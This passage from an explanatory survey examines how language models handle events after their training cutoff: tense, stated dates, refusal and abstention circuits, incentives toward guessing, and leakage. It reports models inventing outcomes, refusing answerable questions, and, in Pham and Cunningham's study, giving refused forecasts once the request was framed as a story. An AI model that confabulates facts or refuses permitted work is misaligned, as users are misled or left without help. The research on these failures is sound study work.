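The 1.7% figure, six of the 351 years, understates how often the tense follows the system prompt for dates that matter in practice. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt, so all six matches must fall within those twelve years. For target years close to the cutoff, the tense therefore followed the system prompt about half the time. A deployed model usually has to cover a gap of a few years at most, so results for years like 1988 or 2223 matter little.

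Larger and newer models gave mixed results. The researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with the same 351 years in the system prompt, without special tuning.

| Model | Stated year matched | Associative year matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
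| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 4B and 9B Qwen models show the split most clearly, since they always state the year they were given and almost never change their tenses to match. But the largest Qwen model changed its tenses for more than half of the years, so the associative year can change. The stated year can also be hard to change, as three of the four Gemma models show. The scoring may exaggerate their failures, because it averages the stated year over ten replies and requires an exact match. Nine replies of 2200 and one of 2023 would average 2182 and count as a miss.

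### Dates in deployed models

When a developer gives a model today's date, users often can't see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 empty and found that the model still had the date, because OpenAI adds it on its own servers. A model that has the date might not use it.

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested this with a July 2025 reform that cut the number of Vietnam's provinces from 63 to 34. The study looked at models that had learned about the reform, meaning that they usually gave the new province when a question mentioned the change. When asked only which province a place was in, most of these models gave the old one. Adding the current date to the system prompt helped little. When answering without reasoning first, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of their answers.

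The date worked better in the question than in the system prompt. When the question began with "As of" and a recent month, all eight models that Phan and Nguyen compared without reasoning gave fewer outdated answers, though one model's drop was too small to be sure of. With reasoning turned on, seven of eight gave none. The researchers suggest that a model may treat a date in the system prompt as the current date, and a date in the question as the period the answer should cover. The outdated answers were about a change that was in the models' training data, so the experiment doesn't show how they would handle an event missing from that data. It does show that a model can have the right date in its prompt and still answer as if it were earlier.

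A date in the prompt can also cause a model to refuse questions it should answer. The prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2 places the date directly below a line that gives the model's cutoff as December 2023. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) searched for dates that would disrupt six open models on questions whose answers don't depend on the date. Only two, both Llama models, lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, at dates such as 1963 and 3846, largely because they refused to answer. One reply included the objection that "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846".

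Moving the stated cutoff to before 1941 or 1963 removed most of the damage those dates caused in the smaller Llama model, so the gap between the stated cutoff and the stated current date somewhat affected whether it answered. But a cutoff in the year 3000 also removed about half of the damage, so the model was hardly reasoning soundly about time. Zahran and colleagues found no significant loss for any date between 2024 and 2026, the dates a real user's prompt would contain.

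### A question about a 2025 election

Suppose a model has no search tool and its training data ends in 2023. Its system prompt gives the year as 2026, and a user asks, "Who won Germany's federal election in 2025?"

If the user first asked what year it was, the model would probably say 2026. The Stanford results support this for the specially tuned OLMo 2 model and the larger Qwen models, but not for most of the Gemma models. They also support the idea that supplying the date may not change the tense the model associates with 2025. If it doesn't, the model would still continue "In 2025 there" with "will" or "is".

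What the model does next is conjecture. The lagging tense might lead it to treat the election as still to come and produce a forecast or an outdated remark about the campaign, which would be a mistake but not an invented winner. Or the model might follow the wording of the question. "Who won" presupposes a result, and the experiment with named events suggests that models readily use the past tense for events they have no record of. If the model begins its reply with "The election was won by", it then has to supply a name. The stated date could even make this more likely, because the model can infer from it that the election is over, but not that its own data stops two years earlier.

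Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the tense of the next verb and the year that a model stated, but they never asked for the outcome of an event after the cutoff. Their closest test used 54 prompts about the most recent holder or host of something, such as the Nobel Peace Prize or the Summer Olympics. The base OLMo 2 models gave an invalid answer to 15% of these prompts and an outdated answer to 81%, and never declined. After supervised fine-tuning, the models declined 54% and gave an invalid answer to 5%. The questions had answers within the training period, so many of the refusals were unnecessary.

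Fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from zero to more than half while the associative year stayed about the same, which counts against the idea that the associative year decides whether a model abstains. The comparison is imperfect because the base models completed sentences and the tuned ones answered questions. A direct test would be to ask the same model about dated events before and after the weight edit that shifts the tense, and count the invented outcomes.

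## Why a model supplies an outcome instead of abstaining

Suppose a user asks a model, "Who won the 2025 NBA Finals?" The model has no search tool, and its training data ends in late 2024. The Oklahoma City Thunder won that basketball championship in June 2025, beating the Indiana Pacers four games to three. The model's data covers both teams, their rivals and the earlier finals, including the Boston Celtics' win in 2024, but not the 2025 result.

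### From the question to the first word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens always add up to 1, so it always has something to output, even if its training data contains little or nothing about the question. An abstention is also text, and it usually appears only if its opening, such as the "I" in "I don't have that information", gets a higher probability than the opening of an answer.

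Suppose the reply has already begun "The winners were the". Few sentences that start this way end with an admission of ignorance, so the next word will almost certainly be a team name. To use made-up numbers, the model might give the Celtics 35%, the Thunder 15% and the other teams the rest. If it picks the likeliest token, it prints "Celtics", and the reader never sees the 35%. The model may then fill in a beaten finalist and a number of games in the same way. With a 20% chance of the right opponent and a 30% chance of the right number of games, the full sentence has about a 2% chance of being true (0.35 × 0.2 × 0.3). The added details make the reply less likely to be correct, even though it reads more like a match report.

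*A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes the general process as predicting plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report a small experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format. The model had no information about anyone of that name, but it continued with "pickleball" because the sentence required a sport.

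These guesses often change when someone repeats the question. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulated answers as arbitrary and often incompatible across samples. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gives three wrong birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the paper. A model asked repeatedly about the Finals would probably vary less, because its training data makes some teams much more likely than others, but it could name the Celtics every time without having any record of the result.

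### Familiar names suppress a default refusal

When Lindsey and colleagues asked about Michael Batkin in the chat format, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him. To find out what had changed, they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features increased or decreased the activity of others, then tested their findings by turning features up or down in the real model.

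One group of features promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find…". These "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever the model is in a chat, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A second group, the known-answer features, responds to names and topics the model has information about and suppresses the refusal. For "Michael Jordan", the known-answer features are active and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers turned these features up for Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Turning them down for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

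The group also examined a mistake that Claude makes without interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who tested Gemini 3 offline, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to name one. Some known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the group turned them down far enough, Claude declined to answer. Apparently his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though Claude couldn't recall a paper of his.

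The NBA Finals question resembles the Karpathy case because both combine a very familiar name with a missing fact, but this is an inference, since the experiments didn't include an event after the cutoff. The explanation of the circuit is also incomplete. Turning up the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity. The researchers say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

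Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and questioned each model about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many signals, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for signals that responded to only one of the two groups, across all four kinds of entity.

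The researchers found one signal for known entities and one for unknown entities, both strongest in the middle layers. The unknown-entity signal responds to "Michael Joordan", the song "Turquoise Submarine" and the film *20 Angry Men*. When the researchers amplified it in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the signal from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Amplifying the known-entity signal reduced refusals only slightly, and not at all in Llama. The researchers had found the Gemma signals in the base model, before post-training, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

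The unknown-entity signal also reduces attention to the name in later parts of the model, which normally copy facts about the entity to the point where the answer begins. An unrecognised name therefore affects both whether the model answers and what information is available for the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues ran one test on material from after the cutoff. They measured how often each signal responded to the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024.

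| Model | Unknown-entity signal responded | Known-entity signal responded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The models evidently treated many of the new titles as unfamiliar, although the signal was absent for nearly half of them in the two Gemma models. Some titles may also have matched older songs in the training data. The test measured only internal activity. Nobody asked the models who recorded the songs, so the test doesn't show whether they would have abstained.

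Unlike a new song, the 2025 NBA Finals have a familiar name, and only the year is new. The year alone might trigger the unknown-entity signal, since changing the number in *12 Angry Men* did, or the familiar words "NBA Finals" might outweigh it. Researchers could find out by using the same tools on a list of annual events from before and after the cutoff.

### The contest between answering and abstaining

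A signal that marks a question as unanswerable doesn't guarantee an abstention. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the contest directly in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They listed 17 tokens that open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and compared them with all other tokens just before the reply begins:

margin = highest logit of any other token − highest logit of an abstention token

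A margin of zero or more means that the leading answer token is at least as likely as the leading abstention token. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, which makes the answer token about 26 times as likely (exp 3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so it gave some indication of whether an answer existed, but it still favoured answering 27% of them. On KUQ, a set of questions about unsolved problems and future events, the rate averaged about 33%, ranging from 19% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 53% for Gemma 3 4B.

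To find the parts of the model responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put adjustable gates on selected components: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the sublayers that process it at each token. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate to open in one run and to close in another. The components whose gates resisted this pressure make up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of each model's components.

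Support for answering builds through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answers or abstains. When it abstains, the margin in favor of answering then drops sharply below zero. When it wrongly answers, the margin keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers and drops too late for the model to abstain. Multiplying the output of selected circuit components by up to three shifted the balance both toward answering and toward abstaining.

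| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Those that promote abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

As invented answers decreased, unnecessary refusals increased. Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold or more almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components even a thousandfold still left many invented answers.

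The two groups of components do not always behave as their names suggest. Removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of all replies from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, which fits their name. But two models, Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini, account for more than half of that effect, and in four of the ten models more replies switched to abstaining than to answering. Removing the answer-promoting components also made the models answer more, switching 31.7% of replies to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and that the models lose this distinction without them.

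On KUQ, a small classifier trained on the circuit correctly labeled 92% of questions as answerable or unanswerable, while the model's own decision, given by the sign of the margin, was correct for 71%. A classifier trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit reached only 72%. So the models contained information about answerability that they didn't use in their replies. The improvement was smaller on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions on which the classifier had not been trained, where accuracy rose from 67% to 76%.

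KUQ is the closest this study comes to post-cutoff events, but nobody can answer its questions, whereas anyone who followed basketball in June 2025 can say who won the Finals. Questions about unsolved problems and distant futures also often sound unanswerable. "Who won the 2025 NBA Finals?" differs from the question about 2023 only in the year, which is the only clue that the model may not know the answer. The 33% is therefore not a rate for post-cutoff questions, and it could well be too low for them.

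The two accounts differ on whether refusal or an answer comes first. In Claude, refusal is the default and familiar names suppress it, while in the ten smaller models an answer builds up first and abstention corrects it late. The accounts may both be right, since the models, their training and the measuring tools all differ. In both accounts, a model can detect that it lacks an answer and still supply one.

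### Inventions in sport, products and science

Once a model starts to answer, how believable its invention is depends on the kind of fact that is missing. A sports result leaves very little to invent, because the teams are known, a final has one winner, and scores fall in a narrow range. A guess can therefore be right by luck, and a wrong guess looks wrong only when the model adds statistics, as Gemini did in its account of the Super Bowl.

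Elections also have a short list of candidates, but the list can change after the cutoff. A model trained on data to early 2024 would have predicted a November contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but Biden withdrew in July. If the model made up a Biden victory, with a state-by-state count, the answer would fit its training data closely.

Products often come in numbered sequences that a model can continue. In a hypothetical example, a model that had seen Apple's iPhone 16, with its A18 chip and larger Plus version, might describe an iPhone 17 with an A19 chip and a 17 Plus. The chip would be right, but the 17 Plus never existed, because Apple dropped the Plus in September 2025 and introduced a thin model, the iPhone Air. Continuing the sequence produces errors when a company changes its lineup, and a reader who confirms the chip may trust the rest of the answer.

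Scientific findings don't come from a list of contestants or a numbered series, but a model can still reproduce their form, with a method, an effect and a journal. A reader outside the field is unlikely to notice a problem. In one example, Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 3B whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. They class this as an open problem, but the model answered that data sharing and patient engagement can improve monitoring. Its margin was +7.94, and a single sublayer contributed +8.27. The example is mild, since many doctors might say the same, but the model presented the claim as an established result.

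*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a cleaner test of 57 models, using 200 made-up Latin names for microbes. The prompt allowed "NA" for an unknown species, but the models classified the non-existent microbe in 33.6% of replies. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. For a model, a real microbe named after the knowledge cutoff would be much like one of these invented ones.

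Grok-4 recognised 96% of the fake microbes as unknown but refused only 77% of the news questions from after the last break in its *LLMLagBench* results. Both prompts allowed it to decline. This gap would be expected if familiar names make a model less likely to abstain than unfamiliar ones do, but the tests differ in too many ways to prove it.

None of these studies documents a model inventing a product launch or scientific discovery from after its cutoff, so the patterns for those two subjects are inferred. The closest documented case is Llama 3.1's answer about lead in workers' blood, which was outdated rather than invented.

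### Why training and grading favour a guess

The circuits show how a model comes to answer, but not why training would leave it inclined to guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation first set out in the 2025 preprint that reported the three wrong birthdays. One part covers pretraining, and the other covers the tests that developers use afterwards.

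The pretraining part applies even to training data without a single error. Any language model can double as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and false, by checking whether it gives a statement more than a certain probability. If the model is bad at that sorting, it must also produce false statements:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of false statements) − δ

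The classifier counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of false statements. The misclassification rate is the classifier's error rate on a mixture that is half valid statements and half false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and those statements' share of the real data.

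Consider a person whose birthday is missing from the data. There is 1 valid date and there are 364 false ones. A model without information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them. It is then wrong about the valid half of the mixture, a misclassification rate of 50%, and δ is 0 because it accepted nothing. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. (Valid abstentions are left out here for simplicity.)

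The question of who won a two-team final has one valid answer and one false one. The same calculation gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/1 = 0, so the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is zero, even though a blind guess would be wrong half the time. The statistical pressure toward error is therefore strongest for questions with many possible answers, such as dates, exact scores and paper titles, and weak for the name of a winner.

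Kalai and colleagues also show that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem concerns facts from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't strictly cover events after the cutoff, but the model has even less to learn from for those events because their outcomes never appear in its data.

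Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain. The second part of the argument is that common tests discourage this. Most of the popular benchmarks that the researchers examined give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of success beats an abstention. If each error costs a penalty *L*, and the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score of a guess is

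*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | +0.08 | −0.84 | −2.68 |
| 50% | +0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 |

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. A penalty of 0.09 is enough to make abstaining better than a guess with an 8% chance of being right. Guessing the winner of a two-team final takes a larger penalty to discourage, because a model that assigns one team a 55% chance still gains on average from guessing at a penalty of 1.

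SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect on actual models. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini ranks above it because its accuracy is slightly higher. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so developers who judge models by accuracy have a reason not to use it.

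For post-cutoff questions, comparing a model's repeated answers would work best on the most arbitrary details, because guesses at these rarely match by chance. Two random guesses at a birthday match about once in 365 tries, while two guesses at the winner of a two-team final match at least half the time. If a model picks one team 90% of the time, two of its answers would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

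The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini under such rules. GPT-4o seems to abstain more readily when the prompt invites it to, which also supports the proposal.

### Objections and replies

Better models and web search would remove the need to abstain only if they made a model always right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer. For post-cutoff events, this argument is only partly convincing. A model with search can easily look up the result of the 2025 Finals, but the argument holds for the winner of a final next month, which is not available anywhere.

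Others conclude from the mathematics that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI disagrees, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is true, but a model could also avoid hallucinating by answering every question with "I don't know", as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B nearly did in *LLMLagBench*. Abstaining only on the questions it can't answer is harder. Nguyen and colleagues' models refused 32% of answerable questions, so small models are still far from doing this.

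A more technical difficulty is defining what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. For a model with data from 2024, "Francis is pope" would remain a fact after his death, while "Leo XIV is pope" would be a hallucination. This definition fits the idea that a lucky guess is still a confabulation, but it doesn't count a stale answer as an error. The 2026 version separates valid statements from errors and assumes that the training data contains only valid ones. It doesn't cover sentences that were valid during training and became false later.

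The incentive argument also explains too little about the differences between models. Developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet even two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 4B, were at opposite extremes in how often they refused post-cutoff questions. Developers also reward some refusals. In a Gemma 2 technical report quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, Google says that training examples that encourage refusals improved the model's factuality scores. Kalai and colleagues' comparisons show which existing models and safeguards a scoring rule favours. To show that the rule causes confabulation, someone would have to train copies of one model under different penalties and then ask each about events after its cutoff.

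## Whether models distinguish predicting from recalling

A model can name the right winner of a final because its training data contained the result or because it guessed well, and the reply may read the same in both cases. The model could distinguish the two in three ways. Its internal states could differ between events its data covers and later ones. Its wording could mark the difference, for instance by using "won" for a recalled result and "will probably win" for a guess. It could also follow an instruction to use only what someone could have known by a given date. A model might do well at one of these and badly at the others.

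### Surprise at events after 1913

A model whose data ends long ago suits the question about internal differences, because thousands of well-documented events lie beyond its cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one called TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly all of it came from books in Harvard's libraries. They then took 2,344 events of 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines, put each description and its year into a fixed sentence, and measured how improbable the model found the words. Researchers call this quantity surprise, and they measured it in bits per byte:

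bits per byte = −ln P(text) / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

P(text) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole description, calculated by multiplying its probabilities for each successive token. Taking the logarithm makes this tiny number easier to work with, and dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. Each extra bit means the text is half as probable. Dividing by the length in bytes (a byte is roughly one letter of English) makes scores comparable across descriptions of different lengths and models that split text into tokens differently. A 50-byte description scores 1 bit per byte if the model gives it a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, and 1.5 bits per byte if the probability is 1 in 2⁷⁵.

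For TypewriterLM and similar models with other historical cutoffs, the score starts to rise shortly before the cutoff and stays higher afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B, whose data covers nearly the whole period, shows no such rise, and its score falls slightly for recent decades. The early rise is unsurprising, since most of TypewriterLM's text dates from 1800 to 1900 and little of it comes from the last years before 1913.

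The probabilities differ for events before and after the cutoff, but some of the difference probably comes from vocabulary. Descriptions of later events contain words such as "Internet" and "Nazi", to which a model trained on text to 1913 would assign a low probability whatever the event was. The published curves also average the scores by decade, so they only show a difference between periods. The model may well assign a lower probability to a description of an obscure event from 1850 than to a description of a famous one from 1920.

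Even a sharp rise in surprise wouldn't make a model abstain. Surprise can't be calculated without the true outcome, which a user asking who won a match doesn't supply. The model simply answers with probable words. In the made-up example of the 2025 NBA Finals, the model gave the Celtics 35% and the Thunder 15%. The Thunder, who won, therefore carry 2.7 bits of surprise (log₂ of 1/0.15), and the Celtics only 1.5. A rule to abstain when surprise is high would block the correct answer and let the confabulated one through. For a signal to produce abstention, post-training has to connect it to refusal, as it apparently did with the unknown-entity signal in Gemma 2.

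Luo and colleagues came close to testing whether models distinguish predicting from recalling. They asked the models, "Do you know about the following event", followed by a description of one of 1,744 events, and asked those that did to explain the event and give the year. The better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions supplied correct information about 20.3% of events before the cutoff and 0.6% of those after it. When the year also had to be right, the figures were 6.2% and 0.1%. The judge, a Gemini model, looked only for correct information, so it gave the same mark to an honest "no" and an invented account of the event. Counting the invented accounts among the failed answers would show whether invention becomes rarer as surprise rises.

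The few correct answers about later events came from journal volumes that the filter should have removed. Some journals that began before 1913 kept publishing, but the library catalogue dated every volume by the first year of the series. The researchers traced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes.

It is hard to tell from a correct answer alone whether a model recalled it or predicted it. Talkie-1930, a historical model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the American president of 1936, and Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that its training data included later text. They may be right, but Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so the model could also have guessed correctly.

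### Guesses told as stories

If a model's wording distinguished prediction from recall, it should be more cautious for events after the model's cutoff, whatever form the request takes. An experiment from 2023 is evidence against this, at least for the models of that time. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events of 2022, which came after the September 2021 training cutoff OpenAI gave for both models.

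The direct prompt for the March 2022 Academy Awards listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The other prompt listed the same nominees and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television, ending with the presenter announcing the winner. Two research assistants together ran each prompt 100 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the actual winner.

| Award | Winner | Direct question | Story | Random pick |
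|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% | 20% |
| Best Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% | 20% |
| Best Supporting Actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% | 20% |
| Best Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% | 20% |
| Best Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% | 10% |

GPT-3.5 improved less evenly. The story raised its score from 17% to 80% for Smith and from 34% to 73% for DeBose, but only from 1% to 2% for Kotsur, because the model named J. K. Simmons as the winner in 83 of the 100 scenes. It never picked *CODA* under either prompt.

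Much of the apparently large gain in foresight in these figures comes from fewer abstentions. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined in almost half the trials and named several people in another 26%. It named a single nominee only 26 times, and 19 of those picks (73%) were Smith. The model already favoured him, and the story removed the option to decline. The story sometimes also changed the guess. Chastain came third under the direct prompt, behind Kristen Stewart and Olivia Colman, but first in the stories.

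GPT-4 often hedged or declined when the prompt asked for a prediction, but when the prompt asked for a scene, it wrote a presenter who announced the result without any doubt. These scenes are not confabulations, because the reader asked for fiction and knows it. But the announcement has the same form as a confabulated result, and it doesn't show whether the winner was a favourite or a long shot.

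Refusals were no better a guide to what the models could produce. Both models refused every time they were asked directly for inflation and unemployment figures. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged predictions that people might use as financial advice. But both models readily gave the figures when the prompt asked for a speech set in October 2022 in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, looked back over the past year.

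GPT-4's figures in these speeches were plausible but unlike a forecaster's. Its inflation rates for October 2021, one month after the cutoff, mostly ranged from 2.5% to 6.25% and were no more accurate than its rates for dates almost a year away. A person forecasting month by month would normally be more certain about next month than about next summer. The results also depended on the speaker. When an unnamed economics professor read the figures to a class, GPT-4's range included the actual inflation rate in only four months. In Powell's speech, its unemployment range included the actual rate every month. Telling the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine made its estimates worse.

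### Might the answers have been in the training data?

GPT-4 may have been recalling the awards rather than predicting them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, and that the user feedback developers later collect for post-training can carry some newer information. Kotsur's 100 wins out of 100 also suggest recall, since news from before October 2021 might have made him a strong candidate but hardly a certainty.

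Pham and Cunningham checked for leaked data by asking both models for things that nobody could have predicted from 2021 data, including the last four teams in the 2022 American college basketball tournament, winning lottery numbers and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. The models failed every time. The research assistants also kept web browsing switched off. The Best Picture result is further evidence against a large leak, because a model trained on reports of the ceremony would probably have learned which film won the main award.

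These checks make it unlikely that the models had much data from 2022, but they can't rule out a little. A few later documents might mention the acting awards but not the basketball, and a model may fail to recall a lottery number even if its data contains it. The checks that the models failed also covered different subjects from the successful predictions. The experiment is good evidence that the form of a request changes whether and how a model commits to an answer, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could predict the Oscars.

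### Text about the future as fiction

A model might write about an event after its cutoff as though it had happened because of what it learned to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, January 2023) compares the training data to the output of a camera. The model's only access to the world is text that people wrote, put online and collected, and it learns to predict what that camera will show next.

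A language model given the opening of a newspaper article dated 2050 could continue it in two ways. It could predict how the world might develop by 2050 and write what a newspaper would then print. Or it could treat the article as something a person wrote before the cutoff and dated 2050, such as a short story, a parody or a thought experiment. All the texts with future dates in the training data were of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models of the time mostly did the second.

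They offer some evidence, which they call weak. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present, even when told to write from a future date. They also showed one version of GPT-3.5 excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether these were authentic. The model often accepted an excerpt dated before 2022 and rejected the same excerpt with a later date. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July and one about midterm elections in a year that had none, so it didn't reliably check whether events fit their dates.

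The researchers themselves give a counterargument. The training data comes from many years, and pretraining doesn't show the model when collection stopped, so a model could reasonably predict that the collection continues with real articles from later years. They suggest training on text in date order, so that the model is always predicting text newer than what it has already seen, or attaching a date and web address to each document. Either method would give the model practice in treating a later date as real.

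Pham and Cunningham's results partly fit the fiction account, because GPT-4's inflation figures depended on whether a professor or the chair of the Federal Reserve spoke the lines. The speaker shouldn't have mattered if GPT-4 was reporting a single estimate of inflation, but it matters a great deal to someone writing a convincing scene. Fiction can still involve prediction, since a novelist who sets a book at next year's Oscars will probably give the prize to a plausible actor.

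Neither study shows whether models treat an ordinary question about a later event in this way. "Who won the 2025 NBA Finals?" doesn't read like the start of a story, and a model that doesn't use the current date may treat it like any other question about past finals. It would then invent a winner while attempting ordinary recall. The experiments on verb tense with named events point towards this simpler explanation.

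### Instructions to ignore what came later

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests the reverse situation, in which a model has learned what happened but has to answer as if it hadn't. The researchers tell the model to assume an earlier date, and they call it leakage if the model uses information that became known only after that date. Leakage matters when testing a trading strategy on past prices, because a model that has memorized the prices will seem to have predicted them. It resembles hindsight bias, the human tendency to find an outcome more predictable once it is known.

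One part of the test uses about 300 disasters, election results and other unexpected events from 2007 to 2022. The researchers typically give the model a pretended current date and ask exactly when a later event happened, such as a ship running aground or a building collapsing. They first ask without any date restriction and keep only the events the model dates correctly, since it can leak only what it has learned. They then set the pretended date a week, a month or a year before the event. Each cell shows leakage with the pretended date alone, then with an added warning not to use later information.

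| Model | 7 days before | 30 days before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% / 38.0% | 34.0% / 9.5% | 12.1% / 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% / 26.7% | 34.8% / 5.3% | 27.9% / 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% / 97.7% | 96.6% / 94.4% | 86.1% / 71.7% |

The warning helped GPT-4o and Claude a good deal but barely helped Gemini. Leakage was higher when the pretended date was closer to the event. Liu and colleagues suggest that models associate facts with rough periods and have trouble telling whether an event came before or after a nearby date.

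They also report that models leak more about events they remember better. That may hold for individual events, but it doesn't explain the differences in the table. Claude and Gemini recalled about 86% and 87% of the events but leaked at very different rates.

The questions make the task harder than it sounds. "What was the exact date when the Costa Concordia cruise ship ran aground" presupposes that the ship has run aground, while the instruction puts the model at a time when it hasn't. A cooperative reader might well decide that the questioner wants the date. (The sample question in the paper has a slip of its own. It sets the pretended date to 28 January 2012, two weeks after the accident.)

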